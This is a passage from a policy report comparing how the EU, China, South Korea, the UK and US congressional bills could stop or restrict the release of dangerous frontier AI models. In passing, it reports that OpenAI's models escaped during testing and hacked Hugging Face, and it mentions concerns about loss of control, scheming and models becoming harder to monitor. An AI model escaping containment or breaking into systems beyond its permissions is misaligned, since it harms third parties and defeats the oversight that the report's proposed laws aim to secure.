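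By late November officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says they also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine or a recall.

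Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during tests and the Act excludes testing before a model is on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger if the company was already selling the model in Europe, since the exclusion covers only activity before a model's launch or first use. The Act also does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", which helps the Commission, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory rather than accidental escapes.

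OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its models' hack of Hugging Face would be retroactive, because the hack happened in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The Commission could reply that the duty to reduce risks had applied since August 2025, or base its case on failings that continued after it gained that power.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three nonprofit organisations, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The organisations call for the full range of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

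### China's security assessment and filing

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface. They exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

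In China, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase comes from older rules on online platforms that can spread opinions or organise people. Regulators apply it broadly, and in practice a company that wants to open a general chatbot to the Chinese public has to file.

The company tests its model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews them and passes the application to the national regulator. A 2024 technical standard sets the tests. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a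 third set of at least 500 harmless questions.

Most of these tests concern content. The 31 risks include discrimination, inciting subversion of the state, promoting violence, and infringing privacy or copyright. A model could pass without anyone measuring how well it breaks into computer networks, the only capability that the June order's classified test covers. Of the four jurisdictions, China has the strictest control over launches, but it designed that control mainly for dangers other than hacking.

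Regulators treat the filing as a condition of launch for generative AI, although the algorithm rules that the measures refer to allow companies to file within ten working days after a service starts. After receiving clearance, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect.

The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025, and more than 600 by the end of that year. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually goes through a simpler local registration. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, which makes unfiled services easy to identify.

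Regulators can warn the company behind an unfiled service, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Cybersecurity and data laws also allow fines. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including unfiled services. By June it reported having dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, a figure that includes products with other violations, such as tools for making fake videos of people without their consent. The regulator can have other agencies block access to services based abroad.

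The measures do not mention publishing weights. A developer that uploads a model for public download is not obviously providing a generative AI service to the Chinese public, because the developer generates nothing for the people who download it. The duty to file falls more naturally on whoever runs the model as a public service. The 2024 standard supports this reading, since it tells companies building on another company's base model to use one that has already been filed.

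A Chinese developer can therefore put a model's weights on an American hosting site without triggering the filing requirement. Many of China's leading developers also run chatbots at home, so the regulator often reviews a version of the same model. But the measures don't require that review to happen before the weights go online, and the copy abroad may lack filters the company added to its domestic app.

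Chinese officials have other ways to influence publication. China restricts exports of some AI technologies, and companies there have strong reasons to follow informal guidance. As in the United States, the published rules may not describe everything the government can make a developer do.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company whose system meets the law's compute test and other criteria for advanced AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how it has met these duties.

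Other parts of the law apply to many more companies. Businesses must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output, and they have extra duties when they use AI in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring.

Companies do not need the ministry's approval to launch a model. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can investigate, demand documents and order the company to stop or correct the violation. An order to stop could in principle keep a model off the market until its developer had assessed the risks, but the ministry would first have to establish a breach.

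Companies can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for ignoring a corrective order, failing to tell users about AI, or failing to appoint a required local representative. A company that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if the ministry issues an order and the company disobeys it. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027.

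A $20,000 penalty is trivial for a frontier developer. A company with customers in South Korea would worry more about the publicity and its relations with the government, which also buys and subsidises AI. The information the law gives the ministry may matter more than the penalties.

### British testing by agreement

The United Kingdom has no law specifically on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models that developers voluntarily give it access to. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. The institute does not certify models as safe, and it has no power to demand access, delay a launch or fine anyone.

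Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and it still needs developers' agreement to test their models. Individual members of Parliament have proposed AI bills, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

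Britain does have laws on particular uses of AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act and ask a court to block it. The act concerns illegal content and child protection, so it might apply to a chatbot that produces illegal images but would not easily apply to a model that is merely good at hacking.

One practical advantage of voluntary testing is that developers may be more open with a body that can't punish them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain's institute has worked with developers before and after launch, and it helped test the safeguards on Fable 5.

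The drawback is that developers can end access at any time. A company that expects a bad result, or is racing a competitor, can launch without contacting the institute. The institute could also receive models later than it does now if US officials treat it as a trusted partner under the June order, even without any change in British law.

### Stopping a release before it happens

China is the only one of the four with a routine way to stop a launch in advance. The others let the developer decide and can act only if they find a problem.

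| Jurisdiction | Developer's duties before release | Can the state stop the first release? | Action after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | No approval needed; an advance restriction may be possible but is untested | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China | Security assessment and filing for covered public services | Yes, for those services; publishing weights is not clearly covered | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
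| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks | No approval needed; the ministry can order a company to stop a breach | Corrective orders; fines of up to about $20,000 |
| United Kingdom | None under a law on frontier models | No | Only under laws on particular uses |

The European position is the least certain. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission could also use its power to restrict a model's availability to block its release, and should know about the model from the developer's notification. A developer would reply that the Act excludes models still in development, so there is nothing yet to restrict. The Commission could answer that developers already have a legal duty to reduce risks during development, and that this duty would protect no one if it could not be enforced until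 after launch. A court would probably find the Commission's argument strongest when the launch was days away.

The timing matters most for open-weight models, because a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. To prevent harm, the Commission would have to act before the model is published.

The Commission has not yet shown that it can act as fast as the US Commerce Department, whose letter took two models offline on the day Anthropic received it. By early December, more than three months after its first requests for information, the Commission was still deciding whether to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic.

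## What the bills in Congress would change

No federal statute clearly lets an official block the release of a dangerous AI model. At least eight bills and drafts in Congress would regulate frontier models, and most would create such a power. They differ on who would hold it, what that official would have to show and whether states could keep stricter laws. As of early December 2026, neither chamber had passed any of them.

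### Eight proposals

The oldest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to start testing them for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior". Developers would have to take part in the testing programme to deploy a covered model, but the department could not block a release because of poor test results. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront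 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. On 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the sponsors introduced the draft, without its sections on subjects such as the workforce, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The new bill included an emergency power to suspend a model.

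Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model, and would require them to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

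Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

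Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The strictest proposals are the newest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has put forward without Obernolte.

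| Proposal | Status | Coverage | Approval needed before release? | Who could block a model, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate | Models above 10^26 operations | No, but the developer must join the testing programme | No one, on the basis of test results |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No | A court, by injunction against a breach |
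| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Introduced in the House | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for larger developers | No | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk; 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | The most advanced systems | No | Homeland Security, for potential catastrophic harm |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Under negotiation | The government, if it judges a model unsafe |
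| Anthropic's draft | Leaked; under revision | Frontier models | No | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Government tests before internal use or release | Commerce Secretary, for unacceptable danger |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Advanced models | Yes | A regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval |

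The next table compares five of them on courts, penalties and state laws.

| Proposal | Court review | Penalties | Displaces state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No special procedure | At least $1 million a day | No |
| Great American AI Act | Ordinary enforcement suits | Up to $1 million a day | Yes, on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | One court in Washington, once an order is final | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Yes, on transparency, audits and incident reports |
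| Senate negotiators' draft | Yes, in federal court | No published figure | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Sponsors promise "due process" | Civil penalties | No |

### Thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules on blocking a model. It borrows California's threshold of 10^26 operations and most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, but sorts developers into three groups. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it deploys one and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. They must also follow a published safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.

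A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess its safety practices at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a less useful one.

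A company must meet both tests to count as large or very large, so a start-up that spent $20 billion of investors' money but had sales of only $40 million would be neither. Only Congress could change this, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This restriction fits the sponsors' wish to spare smaller companies. It also means officials could not extend the law to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if training methods improved.

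The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even if no one is hurt. California's SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If the bill had been law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within three days of having good reason to believe it had happened.

### How an emergency order would work

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk of harm on the scale set out in SB 53. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could also limit who uses the model, for example by allowing vetted hospitals and utilities but not the public.

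The Secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger were too close. A first, provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings on the current facts. The order would have to include the conditions for lifting it. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

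These rules would have changed the dispute over Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic argued that other AI models could write the same attack code. That would not have qualified for the bill's exclusion, which covers risks from information the public can already get, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". But the Commerce Department would have had to explain how the weakness in Fable 5 could lead to deaths or damage on a catastrophic scale, which would have been difficult if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic claimed.

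Under the July text, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. If an official used another law for this purpose, the developer could sue to stop them. Companies would gain from this, since export law bars most lawsuits against the department. But these limits would apply only when the government acts because of such a risk. Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the new limits did not apply.

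### A disputed launch under three bills

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to launch a model, government testers conclude that it can break into power grid control systems without human help. The developer replies that the testers switched off the model's safeguards, which no customer could do.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a developer from releasing a model. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but officials would need to present technical and possibly classified evidence quickly. If the judge remained unsure, the developer could release the model.

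Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before holding a hearing. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but could appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own work. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at the latest. A final order would last 90 days unless renewed.

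The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would decide whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether the model was too dangerous. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law or to the Secretary's authority. If the Secretary dropped the provisional order after 40 days, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it. This could easily happen, since the Commerce Department's June letter lasted only 18 days.

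Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until officials approved it, so the regulator would not have to issue an order on 1 March. MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations for testing, so the company might present a favourable report from its assessor. But if the regulator preferred the government testers' view, the delay would cost the company money every day and have little effect on the regulator.

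The bills differ most when the evidence is uncertain. In that case, the developer could release the model under Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would delay the release for several weeks, and MONITOR would not allow it.

### The case for a power to block

Safety advocates argue that a fine after a disaster comes too late, especially if the developer has published the model's weights. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that private assessors may eventually do most of the checking, but wants the government to run the checks until a private market develops and to keep its authority to act afterward.

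Mandatory testing would be a weaker safeguard without the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must test every frontier model before release but cannot block it. A developer could also launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. A slow or underfunded agency would have no effect on a launch, and a company could ignore a bad result.

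House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies in September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call. He added that the United States would lose its lead over China if it halted AI development. His argument about China is strongest against a general moratorium, which none of these bills would impose directly. It is weaker against an order aimed at one model, since delaying one company's launch for six weeks does not stop its American competitors. A company that wants to slow down may feel unable to do so while its rivals continue, and a legal duty that covered all of them would ease that pressure.

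Another approach is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In addition to the power to block, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability works well for ordinary losses because the company can compare the cost of a safeguard with the cost of an accident. It deters less when the possible damage far exceeds the company's assets, as it would in the catastrophes these bills describe.

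### The case against it

Developers' main concern is that officials will be too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous model may be called before a congressional committee, but few people will notice the benefits lost when a model isn't released. Tests can also mislead, because testers may remove safeguards that real users would face. OpenAI made a related objection to the limits on GPT-5.6.

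The best reply is to set strict limits on how long an order can last and what evidence can justify it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day order, with a right to a hearing, does much less damage than an open-ended licence application, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed. Developers already face government pressure, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, so a statute could give them more protection than they have now. This reply works for the FRONTIER Act but is less convincing for a licensing law, under which a developer has to wait even if nobody has found a problem.

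Developers of open-weight models face a greater risk. They cannot recall a model once it is released, so a cautious official has more reason to refuse them. A law that made them responsible for every modified copy could also end open release.

The July FRONTIER Act addresses part of this. Its threshold leaves out most small open models, and an emergency order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A researcher who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently would not be bound. This protects openness but weakens the law, because an order issued after publication would do little to contain the model. The Secretary would therefore have a strong incentive to act before the weights went online.

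Other critics worry that a President would use the power to reward friends and punish opponents. The concern applies to presidents of either party, and a federal judge recently found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, would make the final decision and would need only to consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security. An administration could delay a company's launch by a month and a half, which might be long enough for a favoured competitor to win its customers.

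The bill includes some defences against this. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must publish final orders, apart from any redactions. These measures would make a long campaign against one company hard to hide. They would offer less protection against a single provisional order, which the Secretary need not publish and which a court could not normally review in time to make a difference. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or so would fix much of this problem while still letting the Secretary act quickly.

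President Trump objects to new restrictions for a different reason. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, Roll Call reported. He is right that officials could already act quickly against Anthropic, but they relied on a disputed reading of export law. Relying on the president's judgment would also give a bad president the same freedom to act.

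### Who should do the testing

The proposals also differ on who should produce the evidence for blocking a model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations, and Anthropic's draft would not require its evaluators to be licensed.

Private assessors could hire specialists faster than the government and might compete to improve the tests, but they could also depend on the companies they assess. The July FRONTIER Act tries to reduce this dependence by licensing assessors, checking their funding and letting officials revoke a licence if models the assessor approved turn out to be unsafe. It also requires assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. However, it gives licensed assessors almost complete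 immunity from lawsuits, which removes one of their reasons to be careful.

There is no market for these assessors yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. This argument seems sound for the first few years. Klobuchar also wants developers to work with government experts on testing, according to Stan.

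Whistleblowers could supply evidence that assessors miss. The June draft protected them from retaliation, but the sponsors left those protections out of the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

### A floor or a ceiling for the states

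In June, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act proposed federal duties for companies in exchange for a three-year ban on states regulating model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data, along with the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws, but the text treated this no differently from preemption.

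Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the minimum standard for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass it in that form but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The July FRONTIER Act moved in that direction. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. A state could argue that its existing law imposes nothing "new", but the ban covers enforcing laws as well as passing them, and the summary would count against that argument.

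The preemption in the July text is narrower than in the June draft but has no end date. The June draft limited it to three years, and Roll Call's September article still reports that limit.

States would keep their general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could probably continue. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, with penalties that grow every day. A month-long breach could cost a developer up to $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A state with no frontier law would clearly be better off. California would get stronger penalties but could no longer respond to a new danger by changing its own rules on these subjects.

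Supporters of preemption want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork," as Representative Scott Peters calls it in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The patchwork is still small because most states have no frontier law and the existing laws overlap heavily. The argument for preemption would be stronger if several states required conflicting tests before a model's release.

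Politicians have since moved away from preempting state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three newest bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under that approach, developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones. The Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's draft would still override state laws, although Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

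### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the MONITOR Act and the Remote Access Security Act. The SAFE AI Act and the Senate negotiators' bill are drafts that have not been introduced, so they cannot lapse.

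Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House then left for a six-week recess, which leaves little time for a vote.

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, which helps the stricter bills. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on. Maria Cantwell, now the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. In October she published her own plan for catastrophic risks. She wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. The draft Thune and Cruz were negotiating would probably have to change to pass her committee.

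Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so Democrats would need Republican support. Several of the proposals already have some, but of the three newest, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

The bills would also need the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In September Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". Two weeks later he signed the Joint Commitment, which states that it may make sense to turn companies' safety promises into law. Since December 2025 he has also asked Congress for a national AI law, mainly to preempt state laws. A compromise might therefore combine a limited power to block model releases with preemption, as the July FRONTIER Act did, but Democrats now have less reason to accept that trade.

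Even if Congress agreed quickly, most of the SAFE AI Act would not start until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, the testing rules and safety standards would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. Until then, his Commerce Secretary could halt a model without the testing system that is supposed to guide such decisions.
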